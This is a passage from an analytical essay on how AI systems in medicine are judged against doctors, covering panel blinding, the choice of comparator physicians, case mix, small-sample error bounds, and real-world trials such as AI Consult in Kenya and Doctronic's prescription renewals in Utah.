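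Independence matters because judges may favour a system they helped to develop or study. MYCIN's evaluators recruited their panel from outside Stanford, while several later teams used co-authors as judges. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), a comparison of two AI systems, went further than most by excluding anyone who had published on AI in psychiatry in the previous two years. This rule keeps out both enthusiasts and sceptics, but it also excludes some of the people who know most about how chatbots fail.

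Judges can also be too closely involved in the human side of the comparison. Some judges in the audiology study had themselves supplied consultations for it. Nobody rated their own, but these judges knew from experience how a person would approach the exercise, which may have made the AI's consultations easier to spot.

A judge's standards also depend on where they work, as the dispute over penicillin in the MYCIN study showed. In the audiology study, one judge rated only Chinese-language consultations and scored the AI 2.34 points above the human audiologists on the five-point scale. The other three judges gave it leads of 0.64 to 1.38 points. The AI's overall lead was 1.75 points in Chinese and 0.91 in English, but the Chinese lead fell to about 1.3 without that one judge. Li and colleagues cannot tell whether the judge was unusually harsh or, as a native speaker, noticed faults the others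 missed. Different human audiologists also handled the Chinese and English cases. The study is therefore weak evidence that the AI has a larger lead in Chinese.

Paying judges makes it easier to recruit busy specialists, but MYCIN's second panel showed that it does not guarantee prompt work. None of the studies in the table compared paid judges with unpaid ones or quick verdicts with slow ones, so the effect of payment or speed on scores is unknown.

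### Which doctors the AI beat

A claim that an AI beats doctors means little unless it specifies which doctors, as a study of skin lesions shows. LaGrego (2026) reports in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* that Anriot and colleagues tested three AI systems and 652 physicians with a set of 1,117 cases. According to Dermatology Times, the cases were a realistic mix of common, rare and atypical lesions, and *JAMA Dermatology* published the study online in June 2026. The AI systems and physicians had to assign each lesion to one of nine diagnostic categories, so the study needed no panel to judge the answers.

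| | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Older AI system | 56.7% |
| Physicians with under 1 year of experience | 59.1% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| PanDerm, with photographs and patient details added | 66.3% |
| PanDerm, magnified skin images only | 72.2% |
| Physicians with over 10 years of experience | 74.2% |

The better version of PanDerm, a recent AI model for dermatology, scored six points higher than the average physician and two points lower than the most experienced physicians. It roughly matched those with three to ten years of experience. It also beat those with under three years of experience, who scored 68.2% according to HCPLive (2026). That figure presumably excludes the first-year group, because it is higher than the average for all physicians.

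The average depends on who took part. On these figures, a group of 80% beginners and 20% experts would score about 62%, and the reverse mix would score about 71%. This difference in mix alone would shrink the model's lead over "physicians" from ten points to one.

Anriot and colleagues also looked at a simpler question, whether a lesion was benign or malignant. PanDerm raised far fewer false alarms, correctly identifying 94% of benign lesions compared with 65% for the physicians. But the expert dermatologists caught the largest share of the cancers, and missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary biopsy.

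PanDerm did not beat a dermatologist with ten years' experience on Anriot and colleagues' nine-way test. Someone who had read only the developers' summary might have expected it to, because the developers had reported in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* that it "outperformed clinicians by 10.2%" at detecting early melanoma. The two results don't conflict, because the tasks were different.

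Many studies include physicians from only part of the range of experience. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, a study of prenatal diagnosis, three language models scored higher overall than an attending physician, who got 80% right, but lower than a chief physician. The study had only one physician at each rank, so the difference between the two could reflect which individuals were chosen as much as their seniority. *Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis* compared models with 15 junior emergency physicians on 154 real patients. DeepSeek-V3 scored 90.0% and the juniors 77.5%, but this comparison doesn't show whether the model would have outscored the juniors' supervisors.

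The choice of comparator also helps to explain why GPT-3.5 beat forum volunteers but lost to a hospital's drug information service.

How well the human experts perform also depends on what they are allowed to use. Physicians did better on MAI-DxO's cases when they had textbooks, and better in AMIE's consultations when they could speak. The audiologists in Li and colleagues' study had no time limit but had to type, whereas they normally meet patients in person.

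The right human comparison is whoever would otherwise do the work, with the tools and time they would normally have. A hospital that already has a dermatologist would compare the AI with that dermatologist.

### When the AI has studied the marking scheme

The AI audiologist scored higher than its human counterpart in all 58 cases. It consisted of GPT-5 with extra tools and a "playbook" of 19 rules for conducting a consultation. To write the playbook, Li and colleagues had another AI model mark practice consultations against the same 21 items that the human judges later used, and then turn the lessons into rules.

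Some of the AI's rules matched items on the list, such as checking that the patient had understood. The human audiologists never saw the list, so one who gave sound advice but didn't write out a plan would lose marks for an omission that the AI had practised avoiding. Blinding the judges doesn't remove this advantage, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

An experiment with parts of the system gives some idea of the effect. Adding the playbook to plain GPT-5 raised its automated scores by 0.94 points for communication and 0.65 for history-taking, but by only 0.09 for the appropriateness of the management plan. Yet human judges scored the complete system 1.18 points above the audiologists on management plans. The comparison is rough because the markers differed, but practice with the list probably explains much more of the lead on communication than of the lead on management.

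A fairer test would give the audiologists the list too, or have outside experts write a new one after the developers had finished the system. Judges could also say, without using any list, which consultation they would prefer for one of their own patients.

### How the cases decide the winner

A random or consecutive sample of patients shows how well a system does on the kind of patient sampled. Difficult cases separate strong contestants from weak ones better, since everyone may get the easy ones right. Written scenarios let researchers include whatever they want to test, but they are tidier than real cases.

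A test made of difficult cases can also rank the weaker performer first. Suppose an AI system correctly diagnoses 60% of rare, difficult cases and physicians diagnose 40%, but on common cases the system gets 90% right and the physicians 96%.

| Share of difficult cases | AI system | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 40% |
| 50% | 75% | 68% |
| 30% | 81% | 79.2% |
| 5% | 88.5% | 93.2% |

With 5% difficult cases, the system's score is 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 90% = 88.5%. The system beats the physicians by 20 points when all the cases are difficult, but trails them by almost five points on the mix that a family practice might see. Among 1,000 such patients, it would make 47 more wrong diagnoses than the physicians. The system and the physicians score the same when about 23% of the cases are difficult, so a referral hospital and a family practice could draw opposite conclusions from the same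 data, but only if the study reported its results separately for each kind of case.

Even large tests can cover a different mix of problems from the one doctors see. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) classified 18,707 questions from six public tests of health chatbots. Managing a chronic disease was the purpose of 5.5% of the questions, whereas chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to US doctors' offices. Preventive care accounted for 2.7% of the questions and 23% of the visits. Visits are an imperfect comparison, since people may ask a chatbot things they wouldn't book an appointment for. Fewer than 0.7% of the questions concerned self-harm or suicidal thoughts, so a chatbot could handle all of those badly and its average score would hardly change.

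Heerschap and colleagues found a gap of this kind in 10,030 emergency records. The better of their two tools rated 13.1% of all patients as less urgent than the reference answer, but it underrated 67.1% of patients in the most urgent category. That figure is less alarming than it looks, because most of these errors were by one level out of five and patients already at the top can't be overrated. A hospital would still want to know the figure, which the overall average doesn't show.

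### Why a small test misses rare errors

If a system makes no serious errors in 100 cases, its true error rate may still be well above zero. Suppose the true rate is 1%. The chance of getting through 100 cases without an error is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, researchers usually look for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

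(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3%

When a test finds no failures, the rule of three estimates the highest failure rate compatible with that result by dividing 3 by the number of cases. Zero failures in 1,000 cases is compatible with a rate as high as about 0.3%. Ruling out a rate of one fatal error per 1,000 patients would take about 3,000 cases without a failure.

MYCIN missed no treatable pathogens in ten cases, but by the exact formula its miss rate across similar cases could be as high as 26%. The AI audiologist won all 58 of its comparisons, which is still compatible with losing about 5% of such comparisons.

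The calculation also assumes that the judges notice every failure. If they catch only half, finding no failures in 100 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of about 6%.

A panel can also miss a serious fault because none of the cases triggers it. One of the AI audiologist's rules is not to recommend urgent care again for reported sudden hearing loss once a specialist has seen the patient about it, even if the patient is getting worse. Li and colleagues point out that this could conflict with a guideline that recommends steroid injections when hearing has not fully recovered two to six weeks after the loss. They say clinicians would have to revise this rule and several others before anyone used the system. They found the problem by reading the rules, which most AI systems don't have in a readable form.

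Researchers can look for rare errors by adding dangerous cases. They should report those results separately, since including them in the average would distort the estimate for ordinary patients.

### What to hide, and from whom

Removing names hides the source only if nothing else reveals it. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compared AI tools that cite medical literature, and each tool's choice and style of citations could identify it. The researchers therefore ran comparisons both with and without citations and treated the version with citations as secondary. They also hid the tools' identities from the people who analysed the results, which few of the studies in the table report doing. An analyst who knows which system is which may unconsciously prefer the calculation that makes one of them look better.

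MYCIN's evaluators hid the fact that a computer was taking part. This is harder today because experts asked to assess anonymous work are likely to suspect that some of it comes from AI. Researchers can still withhold other information. The judges in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* knew that they were comparing two AI systems, but did not know what the researchers expected to find or that the transcripts came in matched pairs. Li and colleagues did not tell their judges what share of the consultations came from the AI, and they never showed a judge the two consultations for the same case one after the other.

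People who helped build a test should preferably not judge the answers. They may remember how a system answered during development, or be attached to a reference answer they wrote. In the Boston emergency study, both judges had settled the patients' final diagnoses, and Brodeur and colleagues list one of them, Adam Rodman, among the four people who conceived the study. The judges recorded the diagnoses before seeing any lists, which reduced the risk of bias, but new judges could have graded the lists against the same diagnoses.

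Blinding may be impossible when the judge is an AI model. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four human experts correctly identified 79% of AI-written research proposals and 72% of human-written ones. Two AI reviewers, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, identified every proposal correctly. Language models tend to favour AI-written text, and removing the author's name gives little protection against that bias.

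### How to read a blinding check

When judges may answer "can't tell", the percentage of correct answers can mislead because every "can't tell" counts as a failure, as it did for the Boston judges. A fairer measure subtracts wrong guesses from correct ones and gives the result as a percentage of all the work judged. Zero means no recognition on balance, and 100 means complete recognition. Bang's blinding index, used in clinical trials, applies the same subtraction to each group separately.

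| | Correct | Wrong | Can't tell or no guess | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston emergency study, judge 1 | 15.2% | 1.2% | 83.6% | 14 |
| Boston emergency study, judge 2 | 3.1% | 2.5% | 94.4% | 1 |
| AMIE in a clinic | 59% | 25% | 16% | 34 |

By this measure, AMIE's judges recognised the source considerably more often than either Boston judge did. The measure still counts "can't tell" as having no idea, so it is better to have judges guess every time and rate their confidence.

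The threshold for success also matters. In *MedCaseAgent* (2026), 32 clinicians each saw five pairs of medical case reports and tried to pick out the AI's. The researchers counted how many clinicians were right about no more than three pairs. They state that someone guessing at random would meet that standard 81.25% of the time, but someone who could recognise the AI's report 75% of the time would still meet it about 37% of the time. The percentage of correct answers across all 160 pairs would be more informative, since random guessing should get between about 42% and 58% right.

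Even a high rate of correct guesses does not prove that the blinding failed, because judges may be guessing from the quality of the answers. Suppose nothing in the style reveals the source, but the AI's answer is better in 80 of 100 pairs. A judge who assumes that the better answer is the AI's will guess correctly 80 times, while one who assumes that it is the person's will guess correctly 20 times.

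Something like the second pattern appears in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025), a study of Dr CaBot, an AI system that presents difficult diagnoses. Five physicians read pairs of discussions, one by CaBot and one by a medical expert. They named the source correctly in only 16 of 62 trials, when guessing would have been right about half the time. They apparently saw a difference but attached the labels the wrong way round, although Buckley and colleagues conclude that they could not distinguish the two. The physicians also gave CaBot's discussions higher marks for quality, and one took a CaBot text for human partly because it was "well reasoned". If these physicians favoured work they believed was human, that bias would have raised CaBot's scores.

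Asking judges why they think an AI wrote an answer helps to separate the two explanations. "It refers to itself as an AI" indicates a leak, while "it missed the diagnosis" is a judgment of quality. The question should come after the ratings, so that it doesn't encourage judges to look for AI answers while they are rating. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), a study of replies to people seeking advice online, experts rated and ranked all the replies before marking any they thought an AI had written.

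Researchers can also check whether the AI still leads on work whose source the judges could not identify. If it does, recognition is unlikely to explain the whole result. The check is imperfect because the quality of the work influences the judges' guesses, so the unidentified work may not be typical.

### What reporting guidelines can do

Readers can assess these choices only if researchers report them. Li and colleagues say their report follows the principles of three medical guidelines. TRIPOD-LLM covers studies of language models in healthcare, CONSORT-AI covers clinical trials of AI, and DECIDE-AI covers early clinical evaluations of systems that support decisions. None is specifically for blinded comparisons with an expert panel, and they don't cover studies of office work or software.

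The audiology paper is detailed enough that a critic can find most of the study's weaknesses in the paper itself. It discloses that some judges were also comparators, that the developers had trained the system on the judges' marking list, and that four of the seven authors worked or interned at a company that makes hearing products. It also explains how the researchers removed surplus ratings when a third judge had marked a consultation by mistake. But following the guidelines did not ensure a strong design, since the researchers did not run a blinding check or publicly register their plan before they began.

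Rajkomar and colleagues propose a similar rule for the cases. The CONSORT guidelines for clinical trials require researchers to report who took part, but not to prove that the treatment works differently for people they left out. Developers of health AI tests would publish a profile of their questions, including the medical topics they cover. A clinic could then check whether the questions resembled its own patients' cases before relying on the score.

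## From panel scores to use with patients

Before adopting a system that experts have rated highly, a clinic needs to know what will happen when busy clinicians or worried patients use it. Researchers have now studied several such systems in use, and have often found small gains or none they could measure.

### Nine steps

*The Problem of Evaluation*, from the 1984 book on MYCIN edited by Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, divides the development of an expert system into nine steps:

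1. Design the system and define its long-range goals.
2. Build a prototype to show that the idea is feasible.
3. Refine it on informal test cases.
4. Formally evaluate its performance.
5. Formally evaluate whether users accept it.
6. Run it for an extended period in a trial setting (field testing).
7. Study whether it is useful on a large scale.
8. Adapt it for wide distribution.
9. Release it, with firm plans for maintenance and updates.

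A blinded comparison with an expert panel belongs to step 4. The developers knew of only a few systems that had reached that step, and of essentially none that had been formally evaluated at step 5. For step 7, they recommended taking measurements, including the system's cost and its effect on users' work, before and after a new group of users received it.

They also assumed that if a system gave expert advice at step 4 but users rejected it at step 5, the cause was something other than the advice, such as clumsy wording or an awkward terminal. That was reasonable for MYCIN, which asked for each fact it needed. With a chatbot, the user decides what to mention, so the advice itself can get worse between the two steps.

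### Small gains for physicians

A trial published in 1999 tested Iliad and QMR, two of the diagnostic programs in the four-program study. The 216 physicians scored an average of 5.7 for their diagnoses before consulting a program and 6.1 afterwards. Some of this small gain may have come from thinking about the case a second time.

The 2026 ALLIANCE trial shows how much a second look can contribute. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that 82 physicians at seven hospitals diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases, first unaided and then with help. One group used Prof. Valmed, a certified AI system for diagnostic support, and the other used conventional search tools. The share of cases in which the physician's first choice was correct rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the AI and from 23.3% to 35.0% with conventional search. If the researchers had tested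 only the AI group, they might have credited its 11-point gain to the software.

The AI group did work faster, taking 94 seconds per case compared with 206. Yesil Science sees this as a danger, because doctors would make the same mistakes more quickly and with more confidence. The trial's researchers found overconfidence and over-reliance among the participants. Still, reaching the same accuracy in less than half the time would benefit a busy clinic. A trial with 82 physicians could also have missed a modest difference in accuracy.

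### Chatbots in the hands of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots help people without medical training, in a randomised study that *Nature Medicine* published in 2026. According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, about 1,300 people in the UK had to identify the medical conditions behind a scenario and choose what to do, such as calling their GP. Some used one of three chatbots, while the control group could use anything else, such as an internet search.

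When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots' underlying models, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in about a third. The models chose the right course of action about 56% of the time, compared with less than 44% for people using them. On both measures, the chatbot users did no better than the control group.

Even when tested without users, the models were therefore excellent only at naming conditions. Their advice on what to do was mediocre, and that advice matters most to someone deciding whether to go to hospital.

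The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out what had gone wrong. Nature Asia (2026) reports that participants often gave the chatbot incomplete or incorrect information, and that the chatbots sometimes produced misleading or wrong answers. A panel grading a model's response to a complete, well-written case would not see the first problem. Bean and colleagues also concluded that simulated conversations do not predict these difficulties. Studies that use AI-simulated patients may therefore miss them, because simulated patients may describe their symptoms more helpfully than real people do.

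The participants were not ill, and people may describe their own symptoms better than those in a scenario, or worse if they are frightened. The models dated from 2024, and a system built to question the patient, as AMIE did before clinic visits, might avoid some of these problems. The study is therefore weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026, but it is strong evidence that a model can score very differently on its own than people do when they use it.

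### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's AI Consult tool checks their work during the visit. Each time a clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis, OpenAI's GPT-4o reviews it and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge but doesn't have to act on.

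*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not, over 39,849 visits. Penda assigned the tool at random within each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits. The panel did not know the study involved AI, so its blinding resembled that of MYCIN's judges. A rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as a clinically meaningful error.

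The table covers the main study period. The error rates follow from the reductions that Korom and colleagues published.

| | Errors without AI Consult | Errors with AI Consult | Relative reduction | Kappa between physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 28% | 19% | 32% | 0.26 |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 0.29 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 0.23 |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 0.22 |

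The physicians agreed little about individual records, but that is more likely to have hidden a difference between the groups than to have created one. A bigger concern is that the physicians saw only the written record. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, so a clinician who had always asked about allergies but never wrote down the answer would appear to improve. Better notes probably explain some of the large gain in history-taking, but they are less likely to explain the fall in wrong prescriptions, which the physicians also found.

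The patients' own reports showed a much smaller difference. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and more than 60% of patients had not answered the follow-up call. The panel found treatment errors in about half of all visits, yet few of the patients who answered said they were not feeling better. Many common illnesses clear up whatever the clinician does, and some errors may cause harm only much later.

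OpenAI funded the study, selected the panel and took part in the analysis. A separate team then ran a randomised trial funded by the Gates Foundation, although two of the trial's authors held stock options in Penda. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that the trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. Researchers telephoned the patients after three and 14 days. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, then decided which patients had experienced treatment failure. Treatment failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

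Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result favoured the tool, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more. The adjustment matters because the groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. The busiest clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group.

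The trial did not establish a benefit to patients, but it didn't rule out a worthwhile one either. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that comments on a clinician's notes.

The same panel also reviewed the records of 2,000 visits and gave clearly better ratings to care with the tool. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. In both Penda studies, experts preferred the care recorded with AI Consult, but neither study showed that patients recovered better.

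A tool can matter a great deal to a few patients while barely changing the overall failure rate. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credited AI Consult and said, "That child would have just gone home." Two weeks may be too short for the harm of missing such a case to appear.

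Rare harms are just as hard to detect. The researchers judged that the tool had caused none of the 33 hospitalisations and deaths during the trial, and they call it "safe" in the abstract. Later in the article they say more cautiously that the trial was too small to detect rare harms and did not show that the two groups were equally safe. Finding no harm among roughly 4,700 patients is compatible with a harm rate of about 6 in 10,000, or some 250 patients a year if AI Consult covered all of Penda's 400,000 annual visits. Comparing hospitalisations and deaths directly would have required more than 100,000 patients.

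### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a 12-month pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The patient answers questions online, and the system can issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of drugs that a licensed professional has already prescribed. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company follows a contract that includes safety and privacy protections.

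Agreement with physicians was part of the case for Doctronic's system from the start. Deseret News (2026) reported the company's claim that the system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. That figure covered treatment plans in general, whereas a renewal requires deciding whether an old plan is still right. Most people who ask for their usual blood pressure tablets probably should have them, so the share of unsafe renewals the system catches would be more informative than its overall rate of agreement.

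In addition to the agreement figure, the state relied on several safeguards described in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The list of about 190 drugs excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics, and Utah clinicians had some riskier drugs removed before the launch. The system must pass uncertain cases to a physician. In the first phase, a physician checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third.

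The results for the first five months came from Doctronic's own physicians. For every 1,000 requests, the published percentages work out roughly as follows:

| | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, but a second accepted the renewal | 43 |
| Neither physician accepted the renewal | 22 |
| AI passed the case to a physician, who agreed that this was necessary | 193 |
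| AI passed the case to a physician, who thought it overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two physicians agreed with 97%. The 97% figure is less informative because nobody gave a second opinion on the 655 renewals the first physician had approved.

The comparison also lacked the protections of a blinded study. The physicians worked for the company and reviewed the AI's recommendation instead of deciding independently what to do. Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small. The state has begun an independent review.

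The reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered, so even an independent physician could miss an unsafe renewal if that information was incomplete. The system can check which drugs a pharmacy has dispensed, but it may not have access to the patient's medical record, which might show failing kidneys or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. If the AI and the physician both lack that fact, they will agree and both be wrong. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) similarly said that, unlike the AI, a pharmacist can measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure.

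The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and in April it called for an immediate suspension. The board argued that every refill is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and ask whether the drug still works. Without these checks, patients may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied in its memorandum that ordinary care often falls short of this ideal. Covering physicians approve batches of refills after a brief look, and pharmacists in most states can issue a limited emergency refill without a physician's approval. The office also cites an estimate that missed medication contributes to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, although difficulty getting a refill accounts for only some of them.

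This is a fair argument against comparing the AI with a perfect doctor. But the office also concedes that a patient's past records matter most in chronic illness, and that a pharmacist or emergency physician can at least see the patient. It decided to encourage but not require access to medical records, partly because the riskiest drugs were already off the list. Yet in the same memorandum the office proposes removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and requiring recent laboratory results for some blood thinners and a diuretic, so the original list evidently included some drugs that need such monitoring.

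After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. The lack of serious incidents is reassuring about the supervised service, but because a physician had authorised every prescription, it does not show what would happen if the physician checked only one in ten.

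By October, Utah's experiment had expanded to include pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

### Would patients do better with AI alone?

In September 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla argued in *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal, that AI working independently will probably provide better care than either a doctor alone or a doctor with AI. They limited the claim to cognitive work such as questioning patients, diagnosing them and managing chronic disease. They had reviewed hundreds of studies, and they expect AI's lead to grow as models improve and doctors who depend on them lose skills. Emanuel described this as a forecast for four years ahead. The Chinese news site IT之家 (2026) summarised the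 article and the response to it.

Their most provocative claim is that a doctor who supervises the AI may make its work worse. Some of the evidence supports them. On the six unreleased cases from 1994, GPT-4 alone scored higher than physicians who used it. In Kenya, Agweyu and colleagues' panel considered 92% of a sample of AI Consult's red alerts mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of those cases, and the panel thought their decision whether to follow it was unjustified in 72%. If experts are right about the quality of the advice, the problem was often how the clinician responded to it. The public's trouble with chatbots could also be an argument for systems that take charge of the consultation.

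John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, replied that some of the cited studies were simulations rather than blinded trials, medicine's gold standard, and that some contradicted the conclusion. Whyte also pointed to research from February 2026 in which most people struggled to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot. The association wants doctors to lead any care that uses AI.

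The stronger form of Whyte's objection is that very few studies have measured what happens to patients. Even AI Consult, which experts rated highly in real clinics, has not been shown to reduce treatment failure. Blinding is a smaller problem because researchers can blind the judges of a simulation, but simulations leave out much of a doctor's work, such as examining the patient. When AMIE advised on real clinic patients, judges rated the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's.

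The evidence so far supports Whyte's view of present care, because nobody has shown that patients do better with AI alone. It does not refute a forecast about 2030, particularly since the patient trials tested models from 2024. It also gives no reason to assume that adding a doctor always helps. A direct test would randomly assign patients, starting with those who have low-risk complaints, to AI alone, a doctor alone or both, and follow their health for months. The Utah pilot comes closest to testing AI alone, but it has no randomised comparison group.

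Both sides have something at stake. Khosla invests in technology companies, and the association represents the profession that AI might replace.

### Reliance, changing conditions, cost and blame

Over-reliance develops only with use, so a panel that grades the AI's answers cannot measure it. Researchers have to observe what users do when the advice is wrong. At Penda, clinicians at first relied on the tool, AI Consult, too little. In the first month, they left nearly as many red warnings unresolved as colleagues who could not see them, and the tool produced no significant reduction in treatment errors. Penda then made the software faster, appointed staff to promote it and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%, against 40% without the tool. AI Consult's later success therefore depended on management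 as well as on the model.

Clinicians in the AI group also began to trigger fewer warnings. The share of their visits with an initial red signal fell from 45% to 35%, while the share in the other group stayed about the same. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, which is encouraging for anyone worried about doctors losing skills. However, some clinicians may have learned to write notes that avoided warnings. Testing their work without the software would show whether the improvement lasted.

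A system and its users can both change after the panel has finished. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians thought it overly cautious. This might correctly approve many of the 87 cases in the table, but it could also approve some of the 193 that needed a physician, so the old agreement rate would no longer apply. Easy renewals may also attract people who would otherwise visit a doctor. Each renewal could be reasonable on its own even if the patient goes years without an examination, and a panel that judges one request at a time would not notice the gap.

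The price of the model may be a small part of the cost of using AI with patients. In the trial, AI Consult's use of GPT-4o cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. This apparent saving excludes the cost of the engineering, training and coaching that made the tool work. Unnecessary tests can also add far more to the cost of care than the software does.

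Someone also has to be liable for mistakes, and even a perfect agreement rate would not settle whether an injured patient could claim compensation. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing the waiver and lifting the limit for renewals in the pilot, because the company was in effect exercising clinical judgment.

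### What regulators ask for

Regulators generally assess a product for a stated use, not a model's overall competence. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to show, through a clinical evaluation, that a device's benefits outweigh its risks when used as intended. They must also keep collecting evidence after it goes on sale. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many moderate-risk devices, often without a new clinical trial, if they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For AI devices, it lets companies submit a plan for future changes, including how they will test them. A panel's ratings can form part of the evidence under either system, but they do not replace monitoring or control of later versions.

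A product can be approved without improving diagnosis. Prof. Valmed was certified but did no better than ordinary search in the ALLIANCE trial.

Some products also fall outside these systems. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so ethics committees and an independent safety board supervised the trial. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal and state law technically bar AI programs from handling prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene in Utah. The state therefore has most of the responsibility for demanding evidence. It requires regular reports and plans to track medication adherence, safety, refill speed, clinic workload and cost. These measures resemble steps 6 and 7 of the 1984 list, although Doctronic supplies much of the data.

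Other states ban certain uses of AI however well a system scores. According to Elizabeth Nolan Brown in the magazine Reason, Nevada bars AI systems from providing professional mental health care, and Illinois bars them from providing therapy. She argues that such laws could keep useful help from patients. A ban prevents harm from a bad system, but it also stops researchers in those states from finding out whether a better one would help.
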